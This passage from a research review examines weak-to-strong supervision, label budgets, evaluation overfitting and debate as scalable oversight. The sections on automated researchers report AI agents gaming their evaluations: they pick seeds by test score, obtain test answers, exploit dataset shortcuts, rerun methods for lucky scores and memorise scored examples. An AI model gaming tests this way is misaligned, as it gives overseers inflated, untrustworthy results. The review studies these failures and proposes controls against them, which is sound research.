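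These figures measure the accuracy of the weak labels, and a strong student trained on those labels might have done better. But more gold labels don't necessarily improve the weak labels. Roberts and colleagues gave one method, Snuba, up to 1,000 gold labels for handwritten digits instead of 100, and its performance didn't improve.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor is also trained on gold labels, for half of the training data. A strong model trained on those same labels should score about as high as the ceiling, so a student with a PGR well below 1 would score below this control. This is a problem if someone proposes the procedure as a way to use fewer gold labels, but not if the small model stands for a person who already knows something about the task.

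In theory, a strong model can still learn more from weak labels than from the gold labels behind them. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses a case in which the gold labels contain some random noise and both models can represent the task well. The weak model trains on $n$ gold labels and then labels $N$ new questions for the student. The part of the student's error that comes from noise is proportional to

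$$\frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{s\wedge w}}{n}$$

where $d_s$ and $d_w$ are the numbers of dimensions in the features that the strong and weak models use, and $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures their overlap. By the same reasoning, training the strong model directly on the $n$ gold labels gives an error proportional to $d_s/n$. With $d_s = 10$, $d_w = 20$, an overlap of 4 and 1,000 weak labels, the student's error is about $4.2/n$ and the control's is $10/n$. When the two models use different features, the supervisor's mistakes look like random noise to the student, and it can average them out over many questions.

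In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tried something similar with current open models. They fitted a linear probe to 500 human comparisons of chatbot replies, used it to label 50,000 more pairs, and trained the chatbot on those. The control was the same chatbot trained directly on the 500 comparisons. An AI judge favoured the probe-labelled version for four of five models, but clearly for only two. The probe-labelled version of Qwen 3 14B won 47% of comparisons with the control and lost 29%. With more gold labels, the control overtook the probe-labelled version between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four models, and by 1,000 for the fifth.

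The probe-labelled model also trained on 100 times as many pairs, which may have helped regardless of how the pairs were labelled. In a separate test on the same dataset, Qwen 3 14B trained on probe labels beat its earlier checkpoint by 71% to 19%, but it beat a version trained on random labels by only 48% to 43%. In a small human evaluation, the probe-labelled models had a clearer lead over the random-label ones. The equal-budget test would be more informative with a third model trained on 50,000 randomly labelled pairs.

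### Splitting a fixed budget

Comparing equal numbers of labels is unfair to weak labels, because they are cheaper. The alternative is to compare what the same money buys. Suppose, with invented prices, that an expert's label costs \$5 and a non-expert's costs \$0.50. A team has \$800 to spend on a yes-or-no task:

| Plan | Gold labels | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 160 for training | None |
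| Weak, with gold validation | 60 for choosing settings | 1,000 for training |
| Weak, then gold | 60 for training | 1,000 for training |

A paper about the second plan might mention only the 1,000 weak labels, which cost \$500. Readers would then think the matching control is 100 gold labels, when it should be 160.

If non-experts are right 70% of the time, each weak label carries about 0.12 bits, and \$500 buys up to 119 bits from weak labels or 100 bits from gold ones. By this measure, gold labels are the better buy if they cost less than about 8.4 times as much as weak ones. But the calculation assumes that the non-experts make independent mistakes. And if the model needs only a few bits to bring out what it already knows, 100 gold labels are more than enough, and the extra 19 bits from weak labels don't help.

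Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off. They priced a gold label at \$1 and a weak one at \$0.10, in an imaginary currency. Qwen1.5 0.5B supplied the weak labels, and they finetuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels and then on gold ones. Validation labels counted towards the budget, but the 8,000 gold labels that had trained the Qwen model did not. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money changed with the budget:

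- **Quantity-dominant, up to \$64:** spend everything on weak labels, because the budget buys too few gold ones to train on.
- **Mixed, \$256 to \$512:** buy many weak labels and some gold ones. After enough weak labels, another dollar does more good if it buys gold.
- **Quality-dominant, \$1,024 and above:** spend everything on gold labels.

They then looked for the cost frontier, which is the best accuracy that any of their methods could reach at each price. Few-shot prompting with weak labels was best at the very smallest budgets. At most others, the best method was to finetune on prompts that each began with two weakly labelled examples. Near the bottom of the mixed range, it was better to buy gold labels for the questions the model was least sure about after training on weak ones, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that gold labels help most where they correct something. With three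 tasks and weak labels at \$0.10, the results were:

| Budget | Finetuning | Finetuning with two examples in the prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Including examples in the prompt raised scores by at most 5 points, usually less, and scores varied by 1 to 7 points between runs. It made little difference whether the examples had gold or weak labels. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt made the task more salient to the model. If so, the gain came from better prompting, not from two extra labels. They also chose the best mixture for each budget after seeing the results, whereas a team spending real money would have to guess it.

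Larger models needed fewer gold labels. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 gold labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but did not work reliably for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten gold labels, the fewest that OpenAI's finetuning service accepted, so weak labels were not the better choice at any budget. GPT-4o-mini was already chat-trained, so it may not have needed even those ten labels, but we can't tell without its zero-shot score.

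### Human and AI labels at real prices

For some everyday tasks, gold labels take little time to produce. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) estimates that one native speaker can label 500 news items by topic in a working day. In its tests on African languages, 400 labels gave 90% of the score reached with the full training set. For sentiment, which was harder, 400 labels gave 78%.

Preference data for chatbots costs more, and AI labels can be better value. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) price a human comparison at \$1.30 and an AI-generated one at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At every budget up to \$1,000, the AI-generated data did at least as well as the human data. With \$13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best AI-data score on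 helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

The human comparisons in this study aren't gold labels, since people often disagree about which reply is better. The two kinds of data also differed in more than their labels. The AI-generated examples included replies written by a finetuned Llama model, and in the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the preferred replies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from imitating good replies, and a run with randomly chosen preferences would help separate that effect from the effect of the labels.

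The few-labels control can itself lower a model's performance. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human comparisons, this fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to get back to the starting level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can damage an ability before there is enough data to improve it. A poor score after finetuning on a few gold labels may therefore be weak evidence about the labels, so the same labels are worth trying in a prompt as well.

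The evidence on mixing is inconsistent. In the same study, mixing human and AI data did not beat the better single source on average. But *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) found that adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained only on synthetic data for fact checking and question answering. Matching that improvement took about ten times as much extra synthetic data. Training order may explain part of the difference between Banerjee and colleagues' result and Mallen and Belrose's. Banerjee and colleagues combined both sources in one training run, while Mallen and Belrose used the gold labels last, when they could correct what the model had learned from the weak labels.

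### Tasks with no gold labels to buy

Weak-to-strong research is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably. Advice to spend the budget on gold labels is useless there, because nobody can buy them for such questions. But comparing weak labels with a few gold ones is still informative about today's benchmarks. If a strong model does as well with 100 gold labels as with many weak ones, it needed little help with that task, and its success with weak labels is poor evidence that they would work on a task where it needs more help.

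The criticism of gold validation labels is stronger when there are no gold labels to train on, because there are then none for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. A method that depends on gold validation labels can't be used as published, so Zhu and colleagues' results without them are the more realistic guide.

Many tasks fall between these extremes because gold labels exist but are very expensive. Mallen and Belrose give the example of finding security flaws in complex software. Their imaginary dollar is the price of one gold label, so real budgets can be converted to their scale. If an expert verdict on a piece of code cost \$10,000 (another invented price), a budget of \$1 million would be only \$100 on that scale. If weak labels still cost a tenth as much as gold ones, most or all of the money should probably go to weak labels. A higher gold label price moves a given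 budget further towards the quantity-dominant end. However, the exact thresholds come from ordinary benchmark questions and may differ for problems that challenge experts. Gold labels for easier questions may also remain affordable, and they make a useful control when labels for the hard ones are too expensive.

The team would also need some of its 100 expert verdicts to test the result. If it used all 100 for testing, it would have none left for training, and a student score of 75% would still have a standard error of more than 4 points.

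## How can test scores rise without better use of the weak labels?

A student trained only on weak labels can still get a higher test score if researchers use gold labels to choose which version of it to report. Its score can also rise because the right answers in a dataset follow a pattern unrelated to the supervisor. PGR goes up in both cases, although the student has made no better use of the weak labels.

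### Choosing when to stop

Burns and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, when to stop training. Students of much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then started to copy the supervisor's errors, and their accuracy fell well before they had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping each student at its best point according to gold labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than choosing it with gold labels. On reward modelling, stopping by gold labels added about 5 points.

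Burns and colleagues call using gold labels to decide when to stop training "cheating" and say it is not a valid method. They also warn that the best accuracy during training may be a slight overestimate, because each measurement is noisy. But most of the improvement may be real. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network with plenty of data, the student passes through an early stage where it fits all the correctly labelled training examples and none of the wrongly labelled ones. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after this stage and settled near or below the weak supervisor's level. Gold labels let researchers stop training before that drop, while the student is still better.

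The choice of stopping rule can also distort comparisons between methods. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping by gold labels instead of weak labels improved results by 15 points with naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the auxiliary confidence loss, which already discourages copying the weak labels. Using gold labels to stop both methods would therefore understate the benefit of the confidence loss by about 10 points for someone who has only weak labels. In its replication, EleutherAI avoided this problem by stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on a separate validation set.

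Researchers can also use gold labels to choose the training examples. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network on gold-labelled MMLU questions to predict when a weak supervisor was right, then used it to select weak labels on five other question sets. The largest student, Qwen3 14B, averaged 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly selected weak labels and 87.1% on those the network selected, about the same as with gold labels (87.0%). This is a legitimate method if gold labels exist for a related task. However, none of the main baselines trains the student directly on the MMLU labels, so it's unclear how much of the 7.7-point gain those labels could have produced without a weak supervisor.

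### How a test set becomes a tuning set

Suppose a researcher trains 100 students that are all truly 75% accurate and scores each on 1,000 questions. The standard error of one score is about 1.4 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 100 will be about 78.4% on average. With a supervisor at 65% and a ceiling at 80%, the true PGR is 0.67, but the best student appears to have a PGR of about 0.90. On new questions, its PGR would fall back to about 0.67.

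Real students tend to agree on most questions, so their scores are less independent and the inflation is smaller. Some random seeds also produce better students, and that advantage can persist on new questions. But a researcher who uses gold test labels to pick the best seed is still using information that the weak supervisor didn't provide.

Burns and colleagues evaluated their students on gold labels many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. A method that suited only the tasks and models used in development would probably have done worse on the held-out ones.

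Repeated scoring doesn't always cause much overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents develop models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. When the agents saw only their scores, performance on the validation data stayed close to performance on data they had never been scored on. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

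### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

In a study Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each from a different suggested starting point, and shared their findings and code. They had no gold labels for the training or test questions, but they could submit predictions as many times as they wanted to a remote server, which scored them and returned the PGR.

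The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. All three tasks had two possible answers, and each had a second test set that differed from the training data:

| Task | Training and similar test questions | Different test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chatbot replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge a mathematics solution | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
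| Judge a computer program | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The researchers tuned five baselines by hand. Two used no weak labels: a highly optimised zero-shot prompt, and unsupervised elicitation starting from the student's zero-shot predictions. Two others finetuned the student on all the weak labels or only on the high-confidence ones. The fifth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that helped the weak supervisor judge.

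The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task, at a cost of about $18,000, while the best human-tuned method reached 0.23. Most of the baselines had a PGR of about 0.2. If the best label-free baseline on the chat task did too, the agents' method recovered 96% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The plain zero-shot control therefore can't explain the result, but a better label-free method might, and the agents' own methods contain most of the parts for one.

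### What the leading methods take from the weak labels

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It combines a CCS probe, which looks for a truth-like direction without labels, with a search for self-consistent answers:

1. The method fits CCS probes to the student's activations at different layers and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The probe divides the examples into two groups without knowing which reply each group favours, so the method chooses the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels.
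2. It gives high weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agree, and very little to those where they disagree.
3. It finetunes the student for one pass on a sample drawn with these weights, using the supervisor's probabilities as targets.
4. It then makes small random changes to the student's added weights and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. This step uses 200 training examples at a time, without labels.
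5. It repeats the process with 16 random seeds and combines the resulting models.

In step 4, a student that gives the reply shown first a 90% chance of being better, and a 10% chance after the replies are swapped, gets a consistency score of 0.8. A student with the opposite preferences gets the same score. Because the score can't distinguish correct preferences from reversed ones, the weak labels have to steer the student toward the correct ones at the start. That may take very little information. If a probe is right on 70% of examples when interpreted correctly, a majority vote among eleven gold labels would choose that interpretation 92% of the time.

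The EM posterior method, which has a PGR of 0.78, mixes the two sources more evenly. It prompts the untrained student in several ways to compare each pair of replies in both orders, then turns the answers into a probability. It also estimates, without gold labels, how reliable the weak supervisor is on different kinds of example, and combines these estimates with the student's probability using Bayes' rule. The student trains on the combined probabilities, its new predictions improve the reliability estimates, and the cycle runs twice.

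Suppose the untrained student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples like this. If the weak label favours A, the combined probability that A is better is 78%. If it favours B, that probability is still 61%. The label changes the student's confidence, but the student picks A either way. A label favouring B would reverse that choice only if the supervisor were right more than 70% of the time.

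| Method | PGR on chat | Information from the weak supervisor | Label-free information from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS and consistency search | 0.93 | Interpretation of the probe, example weights, targets for one pass | Probe direction, consistency of answers |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Labels and confidence | Zero-shot predictions |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels and confidence | Similarity between examples |
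| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Labels and confidence | None |

The confidence curriculum is the best evidence that the weak labels themselves helped. It trains the student on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then on the full dataset at a lower learning rate. It doesn't use the student's zero-shot predictions, yet its PGR is about three times the best human-tuned result. Some of that difference may come from the agents' longer search for good settings.

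Wen and colleagues don't report a run of any of these methods with the weak labels removed. Only the zero-shot and unsupervised-elicitation baselines used no weak labels. An easy control for the EM method would be to train the student on its own zero-shot probabilities and leave out the supervisor's term. A control for the CCS method needs more care, because shuffled labels would lead to the wrong interpretation of the probe about half the time. The control could then fail even if a handful of correct labels would have been enough to choose the right interpretation. A fairer control would use a few gold labels to choose the interpretation and replace the other weak labels with the probe's predictions.

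### Seed selection and dataset shortcuts

Some agents raised their scores by using feedback from the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle. With 16 models to choose from each time, ten rounds can give the agent up to 40 bits of information about the test answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, but they don't estimate how much this added to the 0.97. In some runs, agents also obtained correct test answers, which makes the resulting scores useless as a measure of supervision.

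Other agents found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could judge solutions by counting answers. On code, the researchers had collected programs from many language models to avoid the habits of any single one. An agent learned to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. These methods could produce a high PGR without using the weak supervisor or the student's knowledge.

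The researchers had tried to prevent this by checking that memorised pretraining data couldn't solve the tasks and by balancing right and wrong programs at every difficulty level. Even so, they predicted none of the tricks before running the agents. Using different test questions didn't expose the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held on harder problems. For that reason, Wen and colleagues developed methods only on the chat task and reserved mathematics and code to test whether those methods transferred. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

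### Transfer to other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods developed on chat to the other tasks, allowing changes to the training settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the best human-tuned result. The other method, which relied on the student's zero-shot predictions, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where those predictions were weak.

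Lucky choices on the chat test probably don't explain the 0.94 on mathematics, so the best method seems to have found something more general. But this doesn't show that the weak labels were responsible. A method that mostly draws out the student's own knowledge would also transfer to any task the student already understands, and the failure on code is consistent with that explanation. The mathematics result would be easier to interpret if we knew how well answer-counting alone did on the same questions.

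The researchers then tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this test as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the EM method, whose PGR on chat was well below the best. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the weak labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they asked only for a single-token choice between A and B. They didn't try letting the model reason first.

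The researchers conclude that automated research is already practical on problems with a clear measure of success, and that the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations. Anthropic says the result is "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are now general-purpose alignment scientists, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem that suited automation. It also notes that the agents tended to exploit opportunities specific to their models and datasets. The study is better evidence of how well AI agents can search for methods than of how much information the weak labels supplied.

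### Controls for gains from the evaluation

A shortcut-only classifier predicts labels without any knowledge of the task, using only features such as the length of a solution, how often its answer occurs or which model probably wrote it. Fitting it to gold labels gives a good estimate of how accurate those features alone could be. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and this classifier scores 76%, the shortcut is enough to reach a PGR of 0.80 without the supervisor or the strong student. A student that also scores 76% may still have judged whether the solutions were correct. Researchers can check by testing it on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as mathematics problems whose most frequent answer is incorrect.

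New datasets are a better check than new questions from the same dataset, because a shortcut can carry over to harder questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up to the Anthropic study, used this check. Agents trained models to avoid ten problems, such as deception and flattery. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem, but weren't told that another benchmark existed. On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The study doesn't involve weak labels, but the same design would suit a weak-to-strong experiment.

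Chen and colleagues say their top scores are "biased upwards" despite these precautions, because each is the best of about 150 noisy evaluations. They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of evaluations stopped their agents' tricks only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Agents also differ in how they respond to a score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent kept to general methods even when this lowered its score, while another memorised the examples that determined its score.

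Another option is to reveal less each time. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether a new model beat the previous best, and the agents did at least as well on unseen data as those that saw full scores. With $T$ submissions, the number of possible histories leading to the $j$-th improvement is

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

because the first submission always counts as an improvement. With 50 submissions, about 14 million histories lead to the seventh improvement, so the agent has received at most 24 bits about the validation set. On 5,000 validation questions, that is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracy of every best-so-far model is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other source of information about the answers.

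Keeping the evaluation fixed and outside the agents' control may also help. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that agents' test performance declined during long searches when they evaluated themselves on changing splits of the data. When solutions were chosen using a fixed, hidden set instead, the result after 24 hours was only about 4 percentile ranks below what choosing by the test set would have achieved, and the gap was smaller after 72 hours.

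Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a fresh agent could reproduce a result from a short description of the method and the training data, without the original code or access to the validation set. In ordinary runs, 32-token descriptions were enough at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In runs that encouraged overfitting, 128-token descriptions failed for all 38 overfitted results and for 6 of the 64 others. Researchers could test a weak-to-strong method the same way, by having a new agent build it from a one-paragraph description and train it once on the weak labels.

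Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much a single result depends on luck. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of models that learn to click on a screen, one run succeeded in almost none of 14 attempts, and the researchers took this as a limit of the method. Five runs with different seeds then had success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, an average of 0.53, so the original claim did not hold.

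Repeating a method like the agents' CCS search, which combines 16 seeds into one answer, means training all 16 again. Each label-free control should get as many seeds as the student, and its score should be checked as many times.

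## Do debate and AI feedback still help once simpler controls are added?

Debate between two strong models helps a judge most clearly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. It helps much less reliably when the judge can see the same material, and researchers most often compare it with a baseline that is easy to beat. AI feedback has a similar problem. In one study, most of its benefit disappeared when the trained model had first learned from a teacher as strong as the model giving the feedback.

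Debate and AI feedback both try to improve the supervision a strong student receives, before or during its training. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge (a person or an AI model) picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. The judge-alone baseline is the same judge's accuracy without help. If a judge scores 85% both with and without debates, the debates did not improve accuracy.

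A second baseline is the strong model's own accuracy when asked directly. Suppose the judge scores 70% alone and 80% after a debate, while the debater model scores 90%. The debate helped, but the judge would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Copying requires trusting the model, which oversight is meant to avoid, so a method can be useful without reaching this baseline. A method that exceeds it has combined the judge's knowledge with the model's to get more answers right than copying would.

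### Sandwiching

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) measured both baselines. They used a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at a task than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only check the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with an answer key.

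The participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The stories are about 5,000 words long, and a five-minute limit kept people from reading them in full. The participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which often made mistakes.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, zero-shot | 57.2% | 59.2% |
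| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On QuALITY, people using the model scored 28 points higher than people working alone, but only 10 points higher than the model's best score on its own. On MMLU, they beat the same two baselines by 18 and 10 points, respectively. Since people using the model beat both baselines, neither their own knowledge nor simple deference to the model can explain the result.

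Like label-free scores for a strong student, the model-alone score is a lower bound on what the model can do alone. In the best model-alone method, the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning and a preference model picked one. The participants found other tricks, such as asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. A program could do that too, so part of the remaining 10 points may come from better prompting rather than human judgement.

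The experiment was also small. Each person answered 100 questions per condition, and Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each task because that person did far better alone than the others. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do, although their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

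### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known positive result for debate also uses QuALITY. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters the story but hid it from the judge. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Each question had two possible answers.

| Condition | AI judge | Human judges |
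|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

Debate added 28 points over the judge-alone baseline for both AI and human judges. It added 22 points over consultancy for the AI judge and 10 for people. Khan and colleagues also calculated PGR using the gap between the judge alone and the judge with the story, and debate recovered about 60% of that gap for their best AI judge. The human judge-alone score is less closely matched than the others because a person can't answer the same question afresh twice. It came from a separate set of 24 questions, while the main test used 47.

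The AI judge started at 48% because it had no evidence, so the debates could help a lot just by bringing out the right passages. To separate the effect of the evidence from that of the arguments, the researchers ran debates with only quotes, only arguments, or both. The AI judge did worst with arguments alone and much better with quotes alone than with both. In this setting, the arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer, and most of the benefit seems to have come from finding evidence.

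The researchers had also tried debate without a hidden text. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, it did worse than with ordinary prompting on all but TruthfulQA. Claude 2 did no better on tasks such as MMLU after reading GPT-4 debates than it did zero-shot.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference more widely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each, four AI judges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

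| Debate compared with | Hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Better | Better |
| Judge alone | Better for three of four judges | Better only for GPT-3.5 |
| Judge given the article | Worse | – |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did better alone. The difference was not significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the image task, debate and the judge-alone baseline also did not differ significantly. Debate would have looked successful on every kind of task if consultancy had been the only baseline reported.

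Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate for two reasons. First, developers train models to answer questions directly, so reading a debate may be an unfamiliar task for an AI judge, and finetuning judges for it might help. Second, the debate proposal depends on training the debaters to win, but Kenton and colleagues only prompted theirs.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In the usual version of consultancy, researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, however much the adviser knows. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

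Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability $t_c$ when it is correct and $t_w$ when it is wrong. If the adviser argues for the correct answer in a share $q$ of cases, the judge's accuracy on two-choice questions is

$$q\,t_c + (1-q)(1-t_w)$$

With $t_c = 0.8$ and $t_w = 0.7$, the judge scores 55% when the researchers assign the answers and $q$ is 0.5. If the adviser instead chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the same judge scores 72% with arguments of the same quality.

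Open consultancy, the version in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, is closer to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In practice, the model usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

In the 2024 study, the adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been equally accurate. The researchers compared this arrangement, called open consultancy, with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-article questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally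 well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate.

Debate clearly outperformed open consultancy when the strong model chose the wrong answer. Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted that answer, and adding an opponent made them much more likely to reject it. However, it also made them reject more correct answers. When the model is right 84% of the time, judge accuracy on its wrong answers must rise 5.25 points for every point lost on its right answers to keep overall accuracy the same. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the labels will be used. In training, rewarding wrong answers could teach a model to mislead its judge, so catching a few more of them may be worth some lost accuracy.

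Assigned consultancy is still useful for simulating an adviser whose honesty the judge can't assume. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. This suggests that competition between advisers matters, at least with verifiable quotes. But the size of debate's lead over assigned consultancy is a poor guide to how much debate would improve on ordinary advice. Double consultancy, in which the judge hears two advisers who work independently, is a tougher baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges' existing opinions affect oversight, reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in an earlier study of models trained to debate.

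### Measuring beliefs before the debate

When judges answer both before and after a debate, each judge serves as their own control. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues used this design with 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges in each began with a correct general belief about the topic.

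People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate was therefore about 9 points ahead in final accuracy, but about 19 points ahead in the change from initial accuracy.

The larger figure also has a weakness, because the debate group started 10 points lower. When people change their guesses at random on a two-choice question, the group's accuracy tends to move towards 50%, and reaching 50% accounts for 8.7 of the 16.3 points gained. Going by the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance.

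Two further groups read debates in the same way before going on to discuss the question, and their accuracy started close to 50%. One group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If we pool all three groups, weighted by the sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. So debate probably helps people on these questions, by closer to 10 points than 16.

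Most of the AI judges knew much more to begin with:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. GPT-4o's 84.9% would look like an impressive result for debate without the first column. That column also gives a rough model-alone baseline for the human experiment. A person who copied GPT-4o's unaided answers would have been right far more often than people were after reading a debate.

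The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a correct or incorrect belief about each topic. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the same model scored 91.8% without the instructions, so the debate may only have led it to set aside an assigned belief and use some of its existing knowledge. Carro and colleagues are also concerned that judges may interpret the instructions as contradictory, because they are told to hold the belief but also to revise it if the arguments are good enough.

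Their human result is still valuable because it doesn't rely on a hidden text. They suggest that people gained more because the knowledge gap between judge and debater was larger. The evidence for this is tentative, since they didn't vary the gap directly and they used their own statements, which experts hadn't checked.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) does not assign the models answers to defend. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A second copy, the critic, then decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and both sets of arguments, and rules on whether the solution is correct. The main baseline, open consultancy, removes the critic. In answer-only judging, the judge sees only the problem and the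 solution.

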